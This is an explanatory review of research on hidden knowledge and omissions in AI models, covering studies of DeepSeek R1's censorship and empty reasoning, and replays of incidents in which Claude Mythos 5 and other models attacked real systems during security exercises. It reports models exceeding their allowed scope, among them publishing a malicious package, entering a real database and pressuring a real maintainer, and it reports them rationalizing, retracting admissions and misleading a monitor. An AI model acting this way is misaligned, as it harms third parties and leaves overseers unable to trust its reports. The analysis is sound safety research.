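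| Model | Prompts | Skipped reasoning | Refused | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Sensitive | 75.3% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| 7B | Harmful | 5.1% | 23.0% | 4.3% |
| 7B | Harmless | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 32B | Sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% |
| 32B | Harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
| 32B | Harmless | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The harmful requests serve as a baseline. The 7B model wrote out some reasoning in about four out of five of its refusals of harmful requests, but skipped it in 97 percent of its refusals of sensitive prompts. So the model can reason before refusing, but it rarely does so on these political subjects. It also answered another 44 percent of the sensitive prompts without reasoning, and those answers often resembled official positions.

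Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the full R1 model in *R1dacted*. They collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the internet, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 left its reasoning empty for all of these questions. It gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3 percent of cases and refused in the rest. Because this set included only censored questions, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects to measure how often R1 censors. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the subjects, and at least two-thirds for every subject.

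The two studies disagree about the distilled models, which censored at most 0.3 percent of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues gave them. The studies used different questions, but the prompt format may also have contributed to the disagreement. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker that opens the reasoning, which makes the model start to think. Cyberey and Evans left the model to generate the line break itself. If the software Naseh and colleagues used added it automatically, that would have removed most of the empty traces. An evaluator should therefore check the exact prompt format before attributing an absence to the model.

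### Finding forbidden topics by starting the reasoning

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that a model refuses to discuss, without listing candidates in advance. Their program uses forced continuation, which means it starts the model's reasoning as if the model were already recalling forbidden topics. It then collects the terms the model adds and starts another round from each new term.

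A forced opening can also lead a model to invent topics, so the program checks each term separately. The model writes six requests about the term and then tries to answer them without a forced opening. The term counts as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

The researchers first tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers had published the 36 topics in its safety training. The program found 83 percent of them. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss found 77 percent with fewer prompts. But on a 70B distilled version of R1, direct questions turned up only ordinary categories such as fraud and weapons, while the program also found refusals about Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and censorship itself. Direct questioning's success on Tulu-3 therefore didn't show that it would find the censored topics in R1.

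Rager and colleagues also tested whether empty reasoning is a reliable sign of refusal. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96 percent of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60 percent of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, about 96 of the 150 other responses also had empty reasoning, so an empty trace raises the odds of a refusal by a factor of only 1.5. Some of the other responses were short answers to harmless questions. Others were long statements of official positions, which Naseh and colleagues would have counted as censorship.

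Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause many refusals by itself. When the researchers forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. They also report that the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the next token grew by a factor of about 3.4, but this is a shift toward refusal only if "Sorry" already had the higher score. The model probably recognizes a sensitive subject, then skips the reasoning and refuses.

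Another test shows that this kind of suppression can easily return. The American company Perplexity had retrained R1 models to remove the censorship. The 70B version refused none of ten groups of political topics at full numerical precision, but it refused all ten after compression to 8-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run. Perplexity was serving the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem in April 2025. An evaluator who resamples one version of a model may therefore learn little about the version that people use.

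### An internal direction that controls whether the model reasons

Cyberey and Evans looked for the cause inside the distilled models. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, these models nearly always write either a single line break, which begins ordinary reasoning, or a double one, which leads straight to the closing marker. The researchers turned this into a score for each prompt:

score = P(double line break) − P(single line break)

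A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to begin reasoning. They then compared average activations for high-scoring and low-scoring prompts to get a direction, much as Karvonen and Marks had done for race and gender. For new prompts, position along this direction correlated strongly with the score, and the politically sensitive prompts were the furthest toward skipping.

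Next, they shifted the 7B model's activations along the direction. Shifting them one way made the model more likely to close its reasoning, and the other way made it more likely to begin it. At the midpoint the two were about equally likely. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the activations and kept the prompt the same.

Once the model reasoned, it could list reasons why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China, including political suppression. Its answers about Taiwan are harder to interpret because they changed with the size of the shift. A moderate shift produced a discussion of the island's complicated status, and a larger one led the model to call it an independent nation. The altered answers are therefore not simply what the model would have said without censorship. The direction also doesn't explain why the model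 stays silent. It could be just a learned association between certain subjects and a double line break.

### Topics that reach the trace but not the answer

R1's reasoning isn't always empty. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve requests produced an error or a blank. The other 634 traces all contained at least one keyword from the prompt, but 72 of the answers contained none. Many of those 72 answers were responses to prompts about criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

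This did not happen with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the blockage of the Suez Canal. That is weak evidence on its own, since even at a rate of 11 percent, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases among 20 topics. Stronger evidence is that, across all the topics, answers on censored subjects repeated a significantly smaller share of the keywords in their traces.

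Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1's answers should have contained. They gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason first, and compared V3's reply with R1's answer. Words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's reply. But so did "comment" and "dimension", which suggests that V3 was partly discussing the trace as a document. V3 also censored 13 percent of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected, so it is an imperfect standard.

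In some traces, the model states the restriction. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a trace in which R1 reasons that it must convey the One China principle, the official position that Taiwan is part of China. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. In one of those traces, it recalled the dates of the Tiananmen crackdown and that many people were killed, noted that the subject was sensitive, and decided not to give details. A monitor that reads traces could catch these cases, but not those where the trace is empty.

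Models also leave nonpolitical content from their traces out of their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gpt-oss-120b wrote in its trace that, to avoid confusion, it would not tell the user that one option was false. Such omissions therefore aren't specific to censorship, and the trace can show that the model planned them.

### Testing whether the knowledge is there

When Naseh and colleagues forced R1 to begin reasoning, it reasoned and answered in 97.86 percent of the 10,030 cases. In most of the others, it reasoned but still refused. The effect was much larger than that of most sentences inserted in the blackmail study, perhaps because R1 only needed to start reasoning. But even a full answer could be invented, so someone has to check the facts to show that R1 has the knowledge.

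Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with more than 1,500 verified facts and 90 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often answered falsely. They drew ten responses to each question from that model and from the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The smaller model's ten responses together produced 26 percent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it produced 73 percent. The new training couldn't have taught the model these facts, so it must have had them already, and ordinary resampling had missed nearly two-thirds of what it could supply.

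Forced openings also brought out more facts in Qwen3-32B, but letting that model reason made little difference to its honesty. R1's success once it started reasoning may therefore not carry over to other censored models. Casademunt and colleagues also tested an updated R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning switched on, and all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Surrounding the question with unrelated factual answers raised the scores considerably.

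The models can also recognize their own false statements. The Qwen3 models judged their own answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the same 90 questions on six more recent models, with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, trained on other kinds of falsehood. For every model but the smallest, the probes scored a false political answer higher than a truthful one at least 98 percent of the time. That figure excludes borderline answers, and the probes might partly detect the style of official statements. The larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer political falsehoods, but the probes still worked on them.

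Censorship persists in newer models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests based on harmless claims and 18 percent of those critical of China. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied 64 percentage points less often with the China-critical requests. But Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, so up to 27 points of that difference may have come from a filter outside the model. An evaluator who counts blank responses as omissions by the model would mistake the filter's effect for the model's behavior.

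The models also refuse some political criticism of a kind they can recognize as unlikely to mobilize people. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilize people. Yet when three of these models were asked only to classify such criticism, they correctly labeled 95.2 percent of it as non-mobilizing.

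### What a suppressed concept leaves in the surrounding text

An omission might also be detectable from the words around it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe settings such as an arctic landscape, with or without an instruction not to mention a concept such as a white bear. Its title refers to an experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found it hard to stop thinking of one. The study used 17 concepts in 136 settings.

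The instruction reduced explicit mentions of the concept from 10 percent of descriptions to none. But the descriptions written with the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than those written without it. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Probes could also recover banned concepts from the activations of Llama and two other small models.

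The effect on the text was small (standardized difference d = 0.23). If the differences follow a normal distribution, the description written under the ban would be the closer of the two in about 59 percent of matched pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. An evaluator could learn almost nothing from a single trace and would need about 150 pairs to detect an effect of this size reliably.

The effect may also be smaller, or absent, when the suppression comes from training. In this experiment, the instruction named or described the concept in the prompt, which alone could pull the text toward it. R1's empty traces contain no surrounding text to measure. The method suits the release agent better because its traces contain plenty of text about other matters. An evaluator could compare traces written with and without a reviewer and check whether those that never mention users still drift toward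 related subjects, such as how to undo a failed update. The evaluator would also need a control with an unrelated detail added to the prompt, because any change to the prompt can shift the topic.

### What would look different if the omission were strategic

The evidence can be explained without assuming that R1 is scheming, even though its silence is consistent, hides knowledge that the model has, and serves a purpose for someone. Naseh and colleagues produced the same pattern in a small Qwen model with little training. They trained it on 1,000 ordinary examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers in the training set, the model censored its responses to 82 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent.

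The model also began to censor other political subjects, and it more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics, which it still answered. An attempt to conceal something would not explain missing reasoning on a chemistry question, but learned imitation of empty traces might well explain it.

R1 censors less when the form of the request changes. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English questions, it censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. It showed no censorship when asked to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects. These results fit a response learned mainly from direct questions in a few languages better than they fit an aim to keep the information from readers. Such an aim would give R1 as much reason to distort a translation as to avoid a question.

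If R1 were staying silent strategically, it would write more for the same question in the same language when credibly told that nobody would read its reasoning, and less when told that a frank answer would lead to retraining. It might also weigh those consequences when forced to reason. These studies varied the subject, language and task, but not the consequences for the model, so although their results don't require a strategic explanation, they can't rule one out.

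Rager and colleagues also do not establish how far DeepSeek intended the result. They note that their method can't distinguish topics developers trained a model to refuse from topics the model began to refuse through accidental generalization. Telling the two apart would require access to the training data.

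## Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 package incident

In 2026, Anthropic investigated an incident involving its own Claude Mythos 5 to find out why the model so rarely recognized that the computers it was attacking were real. Unlike the researchers who studied R1, Anthropic could search the model's training records. It could also restart the model from any point in the transcript and read its activations.

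Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the course of 1,881 actions, the model reached the public internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, where most programmers get their Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept calling the setting a simulation.

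Anthropic initially accepted this explanation. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes this and two similar incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. This is a kind of motivated reasoning, because the model favors the conclusion that lets it continue its task.

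### Recognizing the evidence out of context

Mythos 5 did consider that the internet might be real. At action 81, it noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page resembled the real internet. Just before its next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided it was probably in a simulation. According to the July report, it didn't recognize the authorities that issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

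To find out how often the model could have recognized such evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run (the text returned when the model ran a command or opened a web page) to separate, fresh copies of Mythos 5, without anything that had preceded it. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original trace, Anthropic found only three cases, about 1 percent of actions, in which the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. The model described the output as part of the simulation in 72 percent of cases and took no position in 27 percent. Three cases would be only 0.16 percent of all 1,881 actions, so these percentages probably come from a subset of about 270.

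Part of the gap could arise because Anthropic asked the copies for a verdict, while the original model could continue without giving one. But this could explain only the 27 percent of cases in which the original model took no position. When it did take one, it called the evidence real about 1.5 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that the copies didn't know Anthropic had ruled out internet access. Anthropic also points out that security exercises often include realistic details. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that the setting is simulated, and each output is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the odds are still 33 to 1 in favor of a simulation. After five independent outputs, they are about 5 to 2 in favor of a real system. The original model could reasonably discount a single realistic output, but not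 a long series of them, unless it had good reason to believe it was in a replica that would make every output look real.

A fairer baseline would give each copy the original instructions and the output, leaving out only the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. Anthropic partly filled this gap in another experiment, where it gave nine models the same transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, and asked whether the systems were real. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65 percent of its answers, while Mythos 5 was among the models least likely to do so. The instructions therefore didn't force a model to conclude that the internet was simulated. But Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's actions, and might be less candid about its own.

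### Answers that changed with the moment and the audience

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of answers. The rate stayed near 60 percent until about action 170, then fell to about 15 percent by action 250. When the model published the package, around action 1,400, the rate was close to zero. It should have risen, because by then the model had far more evidence that the internet was real.

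Twice, the software running the model replaced the older part of the model's context with a summary, a step known as compaction. The rate fell almost to zero after the first compaction, but after the second, near action 1,690, it jumped to about 40 percent and then settled around 30 percent. What the model acknowledged seems to have depended partly on how much of its history was still in its context.

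Anthropic takes the high rate around action 70 as a sign that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. The answers show that the model could acknowledge the danger when it made its decision, but not that it was already thinking about the danger, because the question itself may have prompted the thought.

Anthropic changed the stated audience to test whether the model was holding something back. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. Removing the reviewer from the release agent's prompt would be a similar change. Anthropic interprets the result as a sign that Mythos 5 suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but says the effect is not large.

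The private note may also have changed more than the audience, because an offer of privacy can suggest that there is something to confess. Anthropic found that its models' answers varied with the wording of questions. A note that asks for equal candor but says operators will read the answer would be a useful control. Even with the private note, 73 percent of the model's answers didn't acknowledge possible harm. The model may not have believed the promise of privacy, or it may usually have had no concern to hide.

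Anthropic also found that the model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers given right after dangerous actions and 17 percent of answers given after other actions. The lower rate after dangerous actions could be a sign that the model was rationalizing what it had just done, but the difference is small. Anthropic adds that more samples from the same actions would hardly make the estimate more precise, because samples from the same action are correlated.

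Mythos 5 sometimes contradicted itself when questioned further. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. At action 81, for example, it first estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

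Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one doesn't honestly report what the model believes. But the model may have had no settled belief and produced an estimate to suit each question. Either way, the challenge gave it no new evidence that the target was simulated, so lowering its estimate of the chance that the target was real looks more like a defense of its plan than a correction.

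### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the actions

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it didn't recognize that they were real, clearer evidence should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript at action 58, when the model was still exploring the network, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload. Each edit changed or added an output to make the setting look more clearly real or simulated, for example by including genuine or fake certificate information. Anthropic then sampled the next five turns.

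At action 67, the evidence that the setting was real raised the share of traces in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89 percent of replays, and the edits again made no significant difference. In one replay, the model wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

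An evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that the edit had restored the missing consideration. But adding doubts about the simulation barely changed the decision, just as removing statements about survival had barely changed it in the blackmail study. When Anthropic asked at the end of these replays whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in 17 percent of replays with evidence of a real system, 10 percent without any edit, and 3 percent with evidence of a simulation. The uncertainty ranges for the 17 and 10 percent figures overlap.

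Only an explicit statement that the systems were real reliably changed the model's decision; raising the possibility was not enough. When Anthropic added a line identifying the server as a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never pursued the upload by its original route. In 22 percent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So whether the systems were real did affect Mythos 5's decision, but it seems to have continued as long as they might have been simulated.

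The original trace also suggests that the model gave little weight to the possibility that the environment was real. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. None of these responses came while it was considering a harmful action. But after reaching the internet, it never systematically tested whether the environment was real, even when its plan led it to search for cryptocurrency, an unlikely part of such an exercise.

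Anthropic also tried adding a user message, near points where the model had taken harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when this reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55 percent with one turn in between, 45 percent with two, and 40 percent with three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted evidence.

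These figures probably don't measure how quickly a reminder loses its effect. The turns between the reminder and the point of resampling apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder. Since Mythos 5 usually stops right after reading a reminder, a transcript in which it reads the rule and continues for three turns is off-policy. That transcript falsely shows the model ignoring the rule, which could encourage it to continue. Still, the experiment suggests how strongly a model's previous actions can influence its next one, and Mythos 5 had hundreds of previous actions in its context during the incident.

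### A model that tested whether the internet was real

An internal research model of roughly the same ability handled a similar situation differently. Partway through an exercise, its target shut down automatically, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. It then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

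Fresh instances of the research model judged 66 percent of the evidence from its period of testing to indicate the real internet. In the original trace, the model classified 31 percent as real, 38 percent as simulated and 24 percent as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. In one respect this comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the research model was already considering whether it was in a simulation when it wrote the trace. Anthropic warns that this also partly explains why the research model's 31 percent is so much higher than Mythos 5's 1 percent. In 75 percent of replays of this period, the model decided that it was in a simulation, so its original conclusion was not a rare mistake.

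When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the one trace that Anthropic had read in July showed an unusual outcome. Anthropic had cautiously treated the model's decision to stop in that trace as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. If every ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping the run, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

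Anthropic then edited the context or prefilled the model's reasoning:

| Change | Stood down within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company and other details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Prefill stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral prefill is a valuable control because its result suggests that interrupting the reasoning may itself make the model somewhat more likely to stop. The effect of the "real" prefill is far too large for interruption alone to explain. The two results of zero are less informative, because even at an unchanged rate of 5.5 percent, an evaluator would need 53 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one stop.

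In the blackmail study, models often returned to their plans after researchers inserted a handwritten doubt. The "real" prefill may have worked better because it settled whether the company was real, and because the model had just encountered the company's name. The result shows that the model would act on this fact once it was certain, but not that it would have stopped if it had merely wondered whether the company was real.

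The model also readily gave up when Anthropic added instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down, and in 40 percent of replays within ten turns of the point where it had considered whether the internet was real. When Anthropic instead showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for simulated ones. The pressure to finish the task seems to have influenced what it believed.

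When Anthropic told the research model that it had explained away evidence that its environment was real and asked whether this was biased, the model at least partly agreed every time. The question was leading, so agreement alone is weak evidence. But models didn't always agree when Anthropic asked them about bias, and Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript in only about 23 percent of answers.

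In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and still continued. Its reasoning raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. Adding further evidence that the company was real, a record showing that it had existed for years, barely changed how often the model acted against the company's website, from 69 to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that prohibited access lowered the rate to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the user lowered it to zero. For this model, changing the evidence about permission revealed an omission that affected its behavior.

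### Reading the models' activations

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had represented internally but not written down. It used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to interpret the model's activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation z. A reconstructor, R, then tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

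error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

An explanation must carry information about the activation for the reconstruction to succeed, but this formula doesn't require the explanation to be true. Explanations often contain invented details. Given a text about the records of a Korean dynasty, for example, the tool might produce an explanation that refers to a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than specific claims, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true.

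They could check such claims against the text the model had read, but nobody can directly observe what a model believes. They therefore tested whether the tool's readings changed as expected. For example, the tool detected less evaluation awareness after they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a particular word in a large collection of text. If an activation closely resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something definite. The tool produces only a score for each word, so its results can be interpreted in many ways.

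When Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The autoencoder gave a similar result. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of them the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although no nearby text did. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the explanation described a real one.

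Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can invent things, and because its verbalizer started as a copy of a language model, the verbalizer might add its own judgment that a payment page looks real. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 also judged most of the outputs to be real, but this didn't show what the original model believed. To interpret the 44 cases, an evaluator would also need to know how often the tool produces such explanations during exercises that really are simulated.

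Anthropic also searched for signs of rationalization in Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. It found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers that described the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Some of the tool's explanations described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that these explanations may not indicate rationalization, because the model was in fact arguing that its environment was simulated and the tool may only have described that argument.

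To try to rule out a spurious signal, Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model said it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable signs in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 of the 225 responses, there was about a 50% chance that none of them would show signs even if the signs were equally common in both groups.

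### Biased or knowingly dishonest

Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though Anthropic doubts that the model's stated confidence was entirely genuine. Bias explains the edited replays better than knowing dishonesty does. If Mythos 5 had already known that the internet was real, it would have learned nothing new from the line identifying a live host, yet it abandoned the original route every time. The line might have removed an excuse instead, but then the model would have had to keep up a pretense for hundreds of actions. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence of what the model had done.

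The private-note result is the best evidence that the model held something back, because a bias in reading evidence should not depend on who will read the answer. But the effect is modest and there was no control for the wording, so it is weak evidence. A model whose reasoning is biased might also notice signs of a real system, give them too little weight, and admit to them more readily in some contexts than in others, without ever planning to deceive.

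Training may have contributed to the bias. Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that the setting was simulated in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes. The setting really was simulated, and Anthropic suggests such training may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain. The behavior became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't think training directly encouraged it.

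Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with a wider range of alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks in which it earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that training can reduce the bias, but it doesn't show what caused the bias.

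The replays have limits that affect both readings. Inserted evidence and simulated tool outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so a model may react to something artificial about them. Anthropic also kept the earlier part of each transcript, including any harmful actions the model had already taken, so a high rate of continued misbehavior may reflect that history as well as the model's judgment at the point of the replay. Because language models graded most of the outputs, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

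Anthropic avoided the inherited history by running new simulated exercises from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. In every harmful run, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. Because these exercises really were simulated, they can't show whether the model would mistake a real environment for a fake one. The software that created the exercises was also set up to provoke misbehavior.

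The bias could mislead a monitor, whatever its cause. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitoring systems, in which a language model reviews an agent's work afterward. The system flagged only about 1 percent of actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, the system flagged about 50 percent.

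Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. When given only the messages and tool activity, the monitor flagged nothing.

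## The UK AI Security Institute's replays of a second incident

In the package incident, Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, so the model had some reason to think the systems it attacked were fake. It had less reason in a second incident, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, discovered in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models in its test internet access, and the system prompt didn't describe anything online as simulated.

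The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get in and turned to an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. In August, AISI could not yet tell when the model had understood it was acting in the real world.

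In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had good reason for this and whether better information would have stopped it.

### Editing a summary instead of a transcript

The researchers edited the kind of summary that compaction produces. Their procedure had four steps:

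1. Compact the incident transcript at the point where Mythos 5 is about to submit the malicious code.
2. Replace misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
3. Add up to 16 clarifications, in randomly chosen combinations.
4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, or ask it a direct question, such as whether proceeding would harm a real person.

A simulator made up the responses to the model's commands, so no action reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 per model.

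Some clarifications were facts, for example that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise. Others stated a conclusion outright, such as that the maintainer was not an authorized target or that the attack would affect real people.

When Anthropic edited one output in a long transcript to replay the package incident, the model's earlier remarks about a simulation stayed in place and contradicted the edit. Starting from a summary reduces this problem because the summary replaces most of the history. But this summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, even when a clarification said that the maintainer was off-limits. In one run, Mythos 5 reasoned about such contradictions. The model may have continued the attack partly because the summary included a plan to do so.

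### What the model answered and what it did

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the clarifications did not reduce its attacks. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of stopping is 11.3 percent. The researchers counted a run as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

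They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues find these three attacks concerning, although they note that operators would usually put such an instruction in the system prompt or a user message. But the instruction also prevented 22 attacks that the 16 clarifications had not, even though one clarification stated that the maintainer was out of scope. Mythos 5 responded much more readily to an order than to the facts that should have made the order unnecessary. Anthropic had seen something similar in the package incident, where a reminder of the rules usually stopped the model if it came immediately before the next action.

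To see what the gap between answers and actions implies, suppose an evaluator asks the release agent whether approving a release would harm users. It says yes in a share q of its answers, but when it is left to work, it approves the release in a share a of runs. If it always held back a release that it recognized as harmful, it could approve at most 1 − q of the time. The share of runs that this rule can't explain is therefore at least:

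gap = q + a − 1

If the agent says yes in 90 percent of answers and approves in 60 percent of runs, the gap is 50 percent. For Mythos 5 with 16 clarifications, a is 1, so the gap equals q.

The calculation assumes that the agent would have recognized the harm even if nobody had asked, so the gap could come from an agent that disregards the thought or from one that never has it. The comparison does show that the agent could reach the right judgment from the information it had. It is better in this respect than Anthropic's test, because the model that answered and the model that acted had the same summary. In Anthropic's test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence without the original instructions.

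With many clarifications, however, a correct answer may require little judgment, because a model that has just read that an attack would affect real people can repeat the summary. The answers after only a few clarifications are better evidence that the model could work out the danger for itself.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5, its successor Mythos 5.1, two versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Opus 5.5, is the newest Opus model and did not attack. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated.

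The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A model that isn't sure who the maintainer is may answer cautiously when asked about harm. An evaluator should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model acts against its own judgment.

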